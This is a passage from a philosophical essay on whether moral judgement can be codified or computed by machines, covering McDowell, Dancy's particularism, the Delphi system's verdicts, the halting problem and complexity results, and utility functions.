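Much of McDowell's essay answers the objection that Clara needs a principle to be consistent. Rational people treat like cases alike, and without a principle she could just be reacting to each friend according to her mood. McDowell thinks this objection rests on a prejudice, which he attacks with an example from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*.

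A pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. He does this correctly up to 1000, and then he writes 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, he insists that he is going on as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits the rule that the teacher had in mind, but it also fits the rule that the number after n is

$$f(n)=\begin{cases} n+2 & \text{if } n<1000,\\ n+4 & \text{if } n\ge 1000.\end{cases}$$

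Asking him earlier what he was doing would not have helped, because he would have said "adding 2 each time", and that answer is compatible with what he did next.

McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that pupils will write 1002. But we tend to explain this confidence by imagining a mechanism in the pupil's mind that reliably produces each number the rule requires. Nothing the pupil has done so far shows that he has this mechanism and not some other, so imagining it gives us no further reason for confidence. McDowell prefers an explanation from the philosopher Stanley Cavell, that people go on in the same way because they share "routes of interest and feeling", a sense of humour and a sense of what is similar to what, all of which Wittgenstein called a form of life. If even arithmetic depends on a form of life, it is no criticism of Clara's judgements that they do too.

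This is a good defence of Clara, but it would prove too much as an argument against algorithms in ethics. If McDowell is right, addition also depends on a form of life, yet pocket calculators can add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) raises a similar problem. If rules never fully capture our grasp of any concept, ethics is no exception, and a moral principle could still have the same standing as the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", which would have been enough for Kant.

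So the difference between ethics and arithmetic has to lie elsewhere. McDowell mentions one difference in another footnote, which is that mathematics has no hard cases. In ethics, people share their form of life only partly, and an argument between reasonable people can end with one of them saying "But don't you see?" McDowell thinks the dispute is still real. The person who says this may be right, and may still persuade the other by describing the case better, though no description will compel agreement as a proof does.

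### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy gives a different reason to expect codes to fail. He is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. He rejects both "breaking a promise is always wrong" and the weaker principle that many people adopt in its place, "breaking a promise always counts against an act", which allows other considerations to outweigh the broken promise. According to his holism about reasons, a consideration that counts in favour of one act may count against another, or make no difference to it.

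The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* uses colours to illustrate how the same fact can be a reason for something in one case and against it in another. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. It no longer gives you any reason to believe that the thing is red, not even an outweighed one. The same can happen with reasons for action. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life, it can be a reason to do it.

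The same is true of jokes. The fact that a remark would be funny is a reason to make it at dinner, but at a colleague's disciplinary hearing it may be a reason to keep quiet, because people would laugh at him. Particularists have terms for what makes the difference. A "defeater" cancels a reason. An "enabler" is a background condition the reason needs, such as an audience that will appreciate the joke. An "intensifier" strengthens a reason, as an overly sombre mood might strengthen the reason to joke.

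Holism is awkward for GenEth, whose learned rule treats an extra point of health as an advantage in every case. But it doesn't follow that there is no code, because the changes might obey rules of their own. For the joke, they might be:

- if the audience would enjoy the remark and its target is not in the room, its being funny counts in favour;
- if its target is in the room and cannot answer back, its being funny counts against;
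- otherwise, its being funny makes no difference.

Generalists, who think that morality consists of principles, reply that rules can let the same feature count differently in different contexts and still be rules that a clerk could very nearly apply. They can cite Kant, who on one reading thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. Other generalists prefer to build the context into the reason, so that "It looks red, and you haven't taken the drug" might count the same way everywhere. But such large reasons would seldom recur, and it is doubtful that anybody acts on them.

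Dancy replies that if reasons depend so heavily on context, it would be a "cosmic accident" if a set of principles fit them. Whether it would be an accident depends on why the reasons change with context. If a joke counts in favour of an action in one case and against it in another because of whom it hurts, it would be no accident that rules about who gets hurt predict the change.

### A pattern to learn

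Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a pattern in our moral judgements even if nobody can state it. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they imagine someone who learns that an act involves breaking a promise and judges it wrong. Then she learns that it was necessary to break the promise to save a life, and she judges the act right. Later still she finds out that many more people died as a result, and she returns to her original verdict. A non-moral fact changes her mind each time. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the argument that they build on such cases:

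1. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like in non-moral respects, as supervenience suggests.
2. People learn these words from finitely many examples and can then apply them to new cases.
3. If wrong acts had no non-moral pattern in common, nobody could do this.
4. So there is such a pattern.

The pattern need not be a single feature. Wittgenstein said that games have nothing in common except overlapping similarities. Chess and tennis both have a winner, tennis and juggling both take physical skill, and people can do both juggling and jigsaws alone. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would say that all four share a disjunctive property: having a winner, *or* taking physical skill, *or* being something one can do alone. A serious attempt would have to be longer, because this property would also count surgery, which takes physical skill, as a game. The property has to be more than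 a list of all the games, because a list wouldn't help people recognise a new one.

Tsu collects several replies from particularists. Jay Garfield asks how anyone could learn the pattern. If it is enormously complex, it seems too much for a child to learn, and if it is short and clear, it is strange that nobody has written it down. Studies by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch suggest that people learn a concept from its typical members and don't look for something that all its members share. Her subjects recognised a robin as a bird faster than they recognised a penguin as one, which would be surprising if they checked both against the same pattern. John Horty's work on default reasoning also suggests that people can use a generalisation and know when to drop it. People who hear that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, but take it back when they hear that Tweety is a penguin.

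But prototypes and defaults give little support to the view that computers can't handle ethics. A program can store typical cases and measure how close a new one is to them, and logicians have formal systems for reasoning with defaults. If moral concepts work like "bird", a machine could learn to apply "wrong" even though the word may have no definition.

McDowell thinks the acts a moral word applies to may have nothing in common except how people with a certain form of life respond to them. In Tsu's example, an elderly man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents, and Chinese onlookers see an act of filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not understand why they are pious. To learn the word, he has to come to see the dances as the locals do.

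That may well be how he has to learn it, but the locals' responses are also part of the world. If pious acts share only the response they would get from people raised in a certain way, anything that could predict that response could pick out the acts. The pattern would be in the people rather than the dances. As Tsu notes, McDowell claims only that there *need* be no pattern in the acts themselves, so he doesn't have to deny any of this.

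### When a pattern counts as a code

Suppose Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that the pattern exists but is too complex for anyone to state. Both sides in this debate accept that even a complete and correct list of the non-moral ways an act can be wrong would not be a moral principle. Like the hospital's lookup table, it would not explain anything.

Grammar is a more hopeful comparison. English speakers say "a big red balloon" and notice that "a red big balloon" sounds wrong. Most of them never learned a rule about this, but linguists can state one. Morality might be similar, with a short code that everyone follows and nobody has yet written down. Or it might be more like recognising a friend's face. You learned to do that from a finite number of meetings, and something in your brain makes it possible, but you could not teach it to a stranger in words.

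The claim about rules holds only if morality is like grammar, because a person has to be able to learn the rules. The claim about verdicts would hold just as well if morality were like recognising faces. A learned system is a natural way to test the argument from patterns, since it starts with no moral principles and learns only from examples.

### What Delphi learned

In 2021, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a program that answers a short description of an act with a verdict such as "It's wrong" or "It's okay". According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, taken unchanged from existing collections on social norms, commonsense morality, moral choices in short stories, and racist and sexist bias. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, had supplied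 the judgements. The researchers did not give Delphi principles about matters such as promises or theft. Training of this kind adjusts a network's numerical parameters until its answers resemble those in the examples, and researchers hope it will then answer new questions as people would.

It largely did, as Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports. Delphi also handled some of the changes of context that interest Dancy. It called ignoring a phone call from one's boss "bad", and said the same when the call came "during workdays", but it found ignoring the call justifiable "if I'm in a meeting". The meeting is a defeater, and Delphi took account of it although nobody had written a rule about meetings.

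Other answers were much worse. When a user asked "Should I eat babies?", Delphi replied "It's wrong", but with the words "if I'm really, really hungry" added, it changed its answer to "It's okay". Brown Political Review's *Artificial Ethics* reports this exchange and says that the first version rated being a white man as more acceptable than being a Black woman. The researchers released updated versions with more protection against prejudice, and the website gained a disclaimer and later a set of conditions that users had to accept. Delphi was also unreliable on legal questions such as whether being in a hurry excuses running a red light, which its makers said it never should. It called becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable", as Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports.

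Delphi's answer about babies resembles the pupil's 1004. Hunger makes it more acceptable to eat most things, and Delphi may have extended that pattern to babies. Its advice about Christmas presents went wrong in a different way. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. The verdicts get stricter as the sum rises, so Delphi seems to have found a pattern, but few parents would set the limit somewhere above $15 million.

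Delphi's 90% agreement with people shows only up to a point that there is a non-moral pattern to learn, because the descriptions it received were not purely non-moral. Anyone who types "stealing money to feed your hungry children" has already classified the act as stealing and picked out the hunger as the thing that matters. McDowell thinks that moral judgement consists mostly of picking out what matters. In his example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She knows about both, and her goodness shows in which fact stands out for her. Whoever reduces a case to a ten-word sentence has already made that selection. And as with the Moral Machine, agreement with people doesn't make a verdict correct.

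Wording affects people's moral judgements too, so it would be unfair to treat every change of verdict with the wording as a sign that Delphi understood nothing. *It's not right but it's permitted* describes an experiment in which 660 participants judged three sacrificial dilemmas, cases where someone harms one person to save others. The researchers asked about the same dilemmas in seven different terms. Participants judged the act more harshly when the term drew attention to its utilitarian side, which the researchers attributed to a wish to protect one's reputation. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since "Is it right?" and "Is it permitted?" are different questions, whereas being really, really hungry should make no difference to whether one may eat a baby.

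Delphi is old by 2026 standards, and its mistakes are poor evidence of the limits of later systems. But the problem it raises is still practical. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that millions of people already rely on chatbots and other AI systems when making decisions.

### Machines without a form of life

In *Can Machines Act Ethically?*, Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025) apply McDowell's essay to machines. They find uncodifiability plausible at first sight, since everyone who has tried to codify morality has failed, but in tension with the ordinary idea that a consistent person must be following some general rule. McDowell replied that shared forms of life can explain this consistency instead. This suggests an argument against learned systems. A finite set of examples never settles how to go on, and people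 go on alike because they share interests and feelings. A network trained on their verdicts learns the verdicts but doesn't share the interests and feelings. So it may agree with them about every case in the training data and disagree about the next one, as Wittgenstein's pupil did after 1000.

The argument gives a good reason not to trust such a system in situations far from its examples. A high average score does little to remove that worry, because most test questions are ordinary. But the argument doesn't show that the system will go wrong. Cavell says that "nothing insures" that people will go on in the same way either. They mostly do, and we also have to observe a machine to find out whether it does. What people write reflects a lot of what they find funny, shocking or alike, so a system trained on enough of it might learn to go on as they would without sharing their feelings.

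McDowell's variation on the pupil fits such a machine well. His pupil writes 1002, 1004 and so on, as he should, but with a sense of dissociation. It no longer seems to him that he is going on in the same way, and his hand just keeps producing the numbers. Something has gone badly wrong with him, although his answers are all correct. If a machine is always in this position, or in a worse one because it has no experience at all, that is a reason to doubt that it understands what it is doing, even if its answers are all correct.

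### Why Anthropic prefers judgement

The blog Love of All Wisdom describes how its writer gave up the idea that robots need rules. The writer had pictured a self-driving car as a long series of if-then instructions, for which a principle from Kant or the utilitarians would be useful. A colleague explained that a car meets far too many different situations for such instructions to cover, so engineers train it on examples. The writer now compares this training to the way people acquire good character.

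The AI company Anthropic has made a similar choice for its language model Claude. The blog quotes a kind of constitution that Anthropic has written for Claude, nicknamed the "soul document". In it, Anthropic says that rather than give Claude "a simplified set of rules", it wants Claude to understand the company's goals, circumstances and reasoning so thoroughly that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself". It also wants Claude to find the best action in situations that such rules would not anticipate.

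The last of these reasons is an engineer's version of McDowell's step 3, that whatever rules you write down, a case will come up that you didn't think of. The remark about constructing rules is less like McDowell, since it suggests that someone with enough understanding could write useful rules, and that the understanding is worth more because it also covers the cases the rules miss. In the discussion below the post, the blog's author adds that AI systems usually have some law-like constraints as well, but thinks these matter only in edge cases. A company might sensibly choose this arrangement even if morality had a complete code, so long as nobody knew the code or it was too long to write out. So the choice shows that good rules are hard to write, but doesn't settle whether such a code exists.

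### No code, but perhaps an algorithm

If McDowell is right about morality as well as about people's outlooks, the claim that moral judgement can be written down as rules is false as it stands. Rules would still be useful. A hospital can write good ones for reminders about tablets, and Clara's maxims about honesty could help a younger friend who knows roughly when to ignore them. A principle that takes judgement to apply can still guide people, but it can't guide the clerk, who has no judgement.

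Even if moral judgement cannot be written down as a code, an algorithm might still give the right verdicts, since Delphi already produces moral verdicts without a code. Some of its verdicts, including ones about babies and Black women, are terribly wrong, but a system with better verdicts would not need a code either.

McDowell himself allows that there might be a good scientific argument, based on a physiological mechanism, for expecting the pupil to write 1002. He objects only to treating the pupil's understanding as a mechanism of that sort. If a good person's brain is a physical system that a computer could simulate, then a computer could in principle produce her moral judgements even if they could not be codified.

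A particularist needs a stronger thesis to rule out an algorithm. Selim Berker has described one, which he thinks particularists are committed to. It says that there is no finite expression for the function that takes all the reasons in a situation, with the direction in which each one counts, and returns the verdict on each act. If this is right, no algorithm could compute the function, except over a limited range of cases that one could list in a table, because an algorithm is a finite set of instructions. Berker argues that the thesis undermines particularists' own account of reasons. They explain a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act, and he doubts that the phrase means anything if there is no finite way to get from what counts in favour to what one should do. Clara's experience doesn't support the thesis either. She found that a few sentences about honesty were not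 enough, which doesn't show that no finite number would be.

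## What undecidability and computational cost show about ethics

In 1936 Turing proved that, for some precisely defined kinds of yes-or-no question, no algorithm can answer every case correctly. If the right thing to do sometimes depends on questions of such a kind, there is reason to doubt the claim about verdicts. Even where an algorithm exists, it may take billions of years to run, which is too long for a robot that must act within two seconds.

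### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program could, for example, go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, so knowing whether this program stops would settle whether he was right. The halting problem is to find a single algorithm that can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

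No such algorithm exists. Suppose someone had written one, H. She could use it to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program p and does the following:

1. D uses H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text.
2. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers no, D stops.

Now she runs D on the text of D. If D stops, H must have output "no", which was wrong. If D runs forever, H must have output "yes", which was also wrong. So no program can do what H was supposed to do.

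This theorem rules out a method that can tell whether any given program stops, but one can often tell whether a particular program does. For instance, a program always stops if its only loops repeat a fixed number of times. And for any one program and input, either a program that just prints "it stops" or one that just prints "it doesn't" gives the right answer, as with the runs of fives in π.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to almost everything else about what programs do. It covers which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not features of its text such as its length. If some programs have a property of this sort and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. Giving the correct moral verdict on every case is one such property. So if the claim about verdicts is true, and programs with this property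 exist, no algorithm can reliably distinguish them from all the others. That would be a problem for anyone who has to inspect moral machines, but it doesn't count against the claim, because a program can be right about every case even if no general test can confirm it.

### The drone that cannot decide

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting problem against the claim about agents. He considers machines that learn their moral principles from data and then answer "algorithmic moral questions": given an act x, determine whether x has a moral property P. Following the psychologists Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene, he adds that x must be consistent with the agent's existing moral commitments. His argument goes roughly like this:

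1. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation, and in time.
2. A machine reaches moral decisions by computing answers to algorithmic moral questions.
3. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can establish whether the machine will answer such a question or go on computing forever.
4. So nobody can guarantee that the machine will always reach a decision.
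5. So the machine is not a moral agent.

His example is a military drone with three commitments: to destroy military targets, aircraft first; to minimise collateral damage; and to respect international law. It has already decided to strike an airbase when civilians gather next to the target, apparently as human shields. The drone now has to compute again whether the strike is morally right. If the computation never ends, the drone flies on and strikes the base without having reached a new decision.

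Step 3 does not follow from Turing's theorem. The theorem rules out a single checker that works for every program, but the drone's makers need one only for the drone. Passamonti thinks they can't have one, because what a machine has learned from data is inscrutable. But we can know that a typical neural network stops without understanding it, because it carries out a fixed number of multiplications and additions, whatever it has learned. If the system writes out its reasoning word by word, the makers can ensure that it stops by limiting the number of words.

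He could have developed the demand for consistency further. In first-order logic, which has the words "all" and "some", no algorithm can tell for every set of commitments whether it is consistent, although truth tables can do this in propositional logic. But this result, too, is about every possible set of commitments, so it doesn't rule out checking the drone's three.

The makers can also ensure that any program gives an answer by adding a time limit. If the program has not answered within two seconds, the drone aborts the strike. Passamonti rejects one version of this idea in advance, saying that an agent is not acting morally if it fails to decide and lets an earlier decision take its course. This is a fair objection to a drone that bombs the base by default. But aborting the strike would reverse the earlier decision, and a conscientious officer might have good reasons to adopt the rule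 "if in doubt, hold fire". One can still doubt that the drone adopts anything for reasons, but that doubt does not depend on whether its program halts.

Step 1 is also too demanding, because if moral agency required a guarantee of reaching a decision, there would be no moral agents. People freeze, panic and run out of time, and nobody can guarantee that a particular officer won't. This contradicts Passamonti's claim that a human operator would always reach a decision, even if only to carry on.

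A time limit guarantees that the drone reaches an answer, but the answer may be wrong, because the drone may abort strikes it should have carried out. So the time limit deals with Passamonti's objection to machines as agents, but it doesn't support the claim about verdicts.

### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe a case that directly challenges the claim about verdicts. An engineer with a villainous past, who seems to have reformed, delivers new software for a railway switch. The code might contain a trap that, on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals, would send a trolley onto a track where people are working. She gives the complete code to a robot, which has to decide whether to release her or keep her in custody. By stipulation, it ought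 to release her if the code is harmless and detain her if it isn't, so the code determines the right decision.

No algorithm can make the right decision for every program she might deliver, even if she truthfully promises that her software always responds quickly and so never loops forever. The proof turns any halting question into a question about a switch. For any program B and input y, we can write switch software that, on receiving a signal n bits long, runs B on y for n steps. If B has stopped by then, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise it leaves the switch alone. This software always responds, and it is dangerous for some signal exactly if B stops on y. A robot that could always recognise dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

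So the claim about verdicts is false if it covers all cases of this kind and the right act depends on what the code would really do. One could reply that the right act depends on the evidence a guard can get. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring the makers of autonomous machines to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. A robot that installed switch software only with a proof of its safety would never let a trap through, but it would have to turn away some harmless programs. If every harmless program had a proof, the question would be decidable after all, because a search through all possible proofs and signals in turn would eventually find either a proof of safety or a signal that springs the trap. It seems right to refuse software without a proof, but not to imprison its author for life because the proof is missing.

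Englert and colleagues admit that their case is artificial, but they don't say how common such cases are, because it is unclear what "most" means for infinitely many programs, and the proportion depends on how the programs are encoded. In everyday life these cases must be very rare, since whether to comfort a friend doesn't depend on how a program would respond to infinitely many inputs. Untrusted software is common, however, and the Michelangelo virus activated only on a particular date, so the trap in the switch is plausible.

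A real switch will also receive only signals up to some maximum length before it wears out. If the software always responds, the question is then decidable, because one can in principle test every signal. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit signals, and testing them all at a million per second would take less than two weeks. At the same rate, testing all 80-bit signals would take about 38 billion years, so answering the question would be impossible in practice.

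### Counting plans

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, asks how fast the cost of moral decisions grows as the problems get larger. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the cost grows with the length n of the input:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
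- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding it takes much longer.
- PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of *memory* that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long it takes.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. "PSPACE-hard" and "PSPACE-complete" are defined the same way, with PSPACE in place of NP. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a number of steps that stays below a fixed power of n.

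Suppose a consequentialist robot already knew what each of its acts would lead to. To find the best single act, it would only have to look at each one once. Plans are harder because acts interact. Grapefruit juice is harmless to most people, and so are the usual tablets for high blood pressure, but some of these tablets are dangerous with grapefruit juice. So the robot can't work out the value of a plan by adding up the values of its parts. If it can choose among a acts at each of s steps, there are aˢ plans:

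| Acts available at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 10²⁰ |
| 20 | 3.2 million | about 10¹³ | about 10²⁶ |

A robot with 4 possible acts at each step could compare all the 20-step plans in 18 minutes, at a billion plans a second. With 10 possible acts it would need about 3,200 years, and with 20 about 3.3 billion years.

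The best plan can be easy to find even when there are many plans. A navigation system finds the shortest route without comparing every route, because each part of a shortest route is itself as short as possible. The robot has to look at every plan only if it has no information about how the values of different plans are related. But many general planning problems are PSPACE-complete, so probably no shortcut works for all of them.

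The robot doesn't really know what its acts will lead to, either. It could use a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and how the probability of each depends on others. Stenseke reports that calculating probabilities in such a network, even approximately, is NP-hard in general. If the robot can observe only part of its surroundings, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps and undecidable for an unlimited future.

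### Duties and virtues

Following rules seems to take less computation than applying utilitarianism. Stenseke cites a 2020 paper in which Lindner and colleagues found that the time to check a plan against a duty-based principle grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Under utilitarianism, checking whether a plan is permissible is PSPACE-complete. But the duty-based check assumes that someone has already classified the acts, for instance as lies or promises.

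Some rules also need far more information than others. Under one simple version of the Golden Rule, you check each possible act against your preferences about how others should treat you. A judge who did this would never send anyone to prison, since he wouldn't want to go there himself. A better version considers everyone else's preferences. With two possible acts, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, that makes 80 billion comparisons. A computer could finish them in under two minutes, but nobody has a list of everyone's preferences.

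Finding the rules that would be best if everyone followed them is even harder. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody would gain by being the only one to change strategy. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard.

For virtue ethics, Stenseke looks only at learning from experience. He leaves out character and emotion because analysing them would take a computational description of a whole human being. Learning can need surprisingly few examples. If one of |H| candidate rules is correct, then

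$$n=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

examples are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, any candidate that fits all of them will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source. Suppose a machine has a million candidate rules for recognising courage, and we want to be 99% sure that it ends up with one that is wrong at most 5% of the time. It needs 369 examples. But finding a candidate that fits them all can be NP-hard, depending on the kind of rule, and someone has to make sure that the correct rule is among the candidates. Without any assumptions about what there is to learn, learning is hopeless. If all eight sequences of sun and rain over three days are equally likely, every method of predicting the weather is right half the time on average.

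Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This seems right for machines that have a deadline and face an open-ended range of problems. But his results mostly concern the worst cases of very general problems, and a robot with four possible acts may never face such a case. Only the results about undecidable problems, a minority, threaten the claim about verdicts, because even a PSPACE-complete problem has an algorithm that always solves it, given enough time.

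### People have limits too

These limits give no reason to think that people can be moral agents and machines can't. People can't compare 10²⁰ plans either, and if a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, the theorems about undecidability apply to people as well. Englert and colleagues don't say whether a human guard would do better than the robot, and it is hard to see how she could. The limits still count against the claim about verdicts, though, since people's inability to answer an undecidable question doesn't make it decidable.

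Limits on memory can even help players cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If perfectly rational players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last one, therefore none in the 99th, and so on back to the first. Stenseke cites a 1985 result by Abraham Neyman that cooperation can be stable if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds.

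### Whether a limited procedure can be the right one

According to a principle usually credited to Kant, "ought" implies "can", so people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. If no agent can find the best plan in time, perhaps no agent has a duty to carry it out, and the right act is whatever a good procedure selects within the agent's limits.

This depends on what "can" means. Suppose an antidote is in a safe and you don't know the combination. You can open the safe in the sense that your fingers can turn the dial to the right numbers, but not in the sense of knowing how to open it. In the first sense, the robot can carry out the best plan, since it is able to take each step, so it has no excuse under the principle. In the second sense it can't, so it is excused.

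If the second sense is the one that matters, the right act for a robot with two seconds and a fixed amount of memory might be whatever the best two-second program for that memory would choose. Such a program must exist, because only finitely many programs fit into the memory, and for at least one of them no other is better. The claim about verdicts would then be true for that robot almost by definition.

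But this success doesn't achieve much. We may never know which program is best. Ranking the programs requires a standard for their results, and even the best program will sometimes fall short of that standard. Two robots in the same room would also have different duties if one had a faster processor. This doesn't violate supervenience, since the processors differ, but it may seem odd that a robot's duties to a patient on the floor depend on its processor speed.

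It seems better to keep the criterion of rightness separate from the decision procedure, as Bales did. A limited procedure can then be right to use even though it sometimes picks the wrong act. If a doctor in an emergency follows the best decision procedure available and misses the best treatment, she has made a mistake, but nobody should blame her.

### Good enough

An approximation algorithm may miss the best result, but it runs quickly and guarantees a result within a certain distance of the best. Suppose a rescue boat can carry 10 kg of medical supplies. One crate weighs 6 kg and would treat 66 people, and two others weigh 5 kg and would treat 50 people each. A quick method is to load crates in order of people treated per kilogram until the next one doesn't fit, and then to compare that load with the single crate that would treat the most people. The better of the two always treats at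 least half as many people as the best possible load. Here the method results in loading the 6 kg crate, which treats 66 people, although the two 5 kg crates would have treated 100.

The method's choice was wrong if only the best load is right, but its choices are always permissible if it is enough to treat at least half as many people as possible. Few people would accept such a low threshold. Other algorithms for this problem, however, can get as close to the best load as one likes by taking more steps.

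Even with the low threshold, the quick method can't always show whether someone else's choice was wrong. Suppose a tired volunteer has loaded only one of the 5 kg crates, enough to treat 50 people. The quick method shows only that the best load would treat between 66 and 132, so the threshold is somewhere between 33 and 66. That leaves open whether the volunteer did something wrong, but the claim about verdicts requires an answer about him too.

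For other problems there is probably no fast method with any such guarantee. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may be misbehaving. This is a "restless bandit" problem, in which one has to divide limited attention among things that keep changing. In general, it is PSPACE-hard even to tell whether the best policy would achieve anything at all. For the railway switch, it is unclear what an approximation would be, since the robot either releases the engineer or does not.

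A guarantee of "at least half as good" also requires a scale on which one result can be half as good as another. The boat's crew can count the people they treat, but it is much less clear what "half as good" would mean for a plan that treats more patients by lying to some of them.

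## Preferences and values that cannot be put on one scale

You can rank one rescue plan above another without measuring how much better it is. Critics of machine ethics often assume that a computer needs that measurement. *Do androids dream of being good people?* holds that an algorithm can evaluate consequences only in numerical form, and objects to treating a person as "a vector of numbers". If the assumption is right, an algorithm can't deal with values that a single number can't measure.

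### What a single number requires

A utility function gives each option a number, so that one option gets a higher number than another exactly when it is better, and the same number exactly when the two are equally good. Such a function exists only if the preferences behind it meet certain conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. So either one is better or they are equally good.
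- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if a series of options, each at least as good as B, gets closer and closer to A, then A is at least as good as B too. The same holds with "at most as good as".

Completeness and transitivity are enough for a finite list of options, since one can rank the options and number the places. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that all three conditions are enough when the options are combinations of measurable quantities, such as amounts of safety and comfort.

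These numbers give only an order, so three options numbered 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be numbered 1, 2 and 300. For a robot that multiplies values by probabilities, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers must matter too. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get such numbers from preferences between gambles. Their version of continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. They also require independence, which means that if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. The preferences then fix a scale on which the better gamble always has the higher expected value. Only the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

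This gives the care robot's programmer a way to find the number he had more or less made up. If Mrs Novak is indifferent between a second request about her tablet and a 1 in 500 risk of a stroke, then a stroke is 500 times as bad for her as a second request. But the method works only if her preferences meet the conditions.

### Absolute priority

Some values seem to take priority over others, whatever the amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* cites the philosopher James Griffin, who says that one value "trumps" another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. A lexicographic order ranks options in this way, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter, and by their second only when the first is the same. A driverless car that ranked routes by safety and then comfort would prefer the safer route,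 however small the difference, and would compare comfort only when two routes were equally safe.

This order is complete and transitive but not continuous. Routes with comfort 0 and safety 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on all beat a route with comfort 1 and safety 0. But they approach a route with comfort 0 and safety 0, which loses to the route with comfort 1 and safety 0.

If safety and comfort can take any real number as their value, no utility function represents this order:

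1. Suppose that a function u did. At each level of safety x, a route with comfort 1 is better than a route with comfort 0, so u(x, 1) > u(x, 0). Between any two different numbers there is a fraction, so pick one between these two and call it q(x).
2. If x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), so q(x′) is greater than q(x).
3. So every real number x has a fraction of its own.
4. But there are more real numbers than fractions, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century. So there is no such function.

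A program for comparing two routes, a and b, nevertheless needs only two lines:

```
if a.safety != b.safety: return a.safety > b.safety
return a.comfort > b.comfort
```

It returns "true" if a is better than b, and a clerk could follow it without knowing what safety is.

This example is slightly weaker than it looks, because the proof needs all the real numbers and a computer can't store most of them exactly. Any complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if its options can be numbered first, second, third and so on, even without end. For instance, if a hospital saves L lives and m pounds, the formula L + m/(1 + m) always puts lives first, because the fraction never reaches 1. So a utility function exists for the routes that a real car could compare, although the program doesn't need it.

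On reflection, people also rarely want one value to have absolute priority. A car programmed to put safety absolutely first would never drive anywhere if every journey added some risk. Its makers could program it to ignore differences in risk below some threshold, but they would have to choose the threshold.

### Neither better nor equal

A different problem arises when preferences are incomplete, so that for some pairs of options neither is better and they are not equally good. In one of Joseph Raz's examples, someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one. But it seems wrong that a slightly larger office would make the legal career better.

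Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the Small Improvement Argument. Its general form is:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because it is better than A.
5. So A and B are not equally good either.

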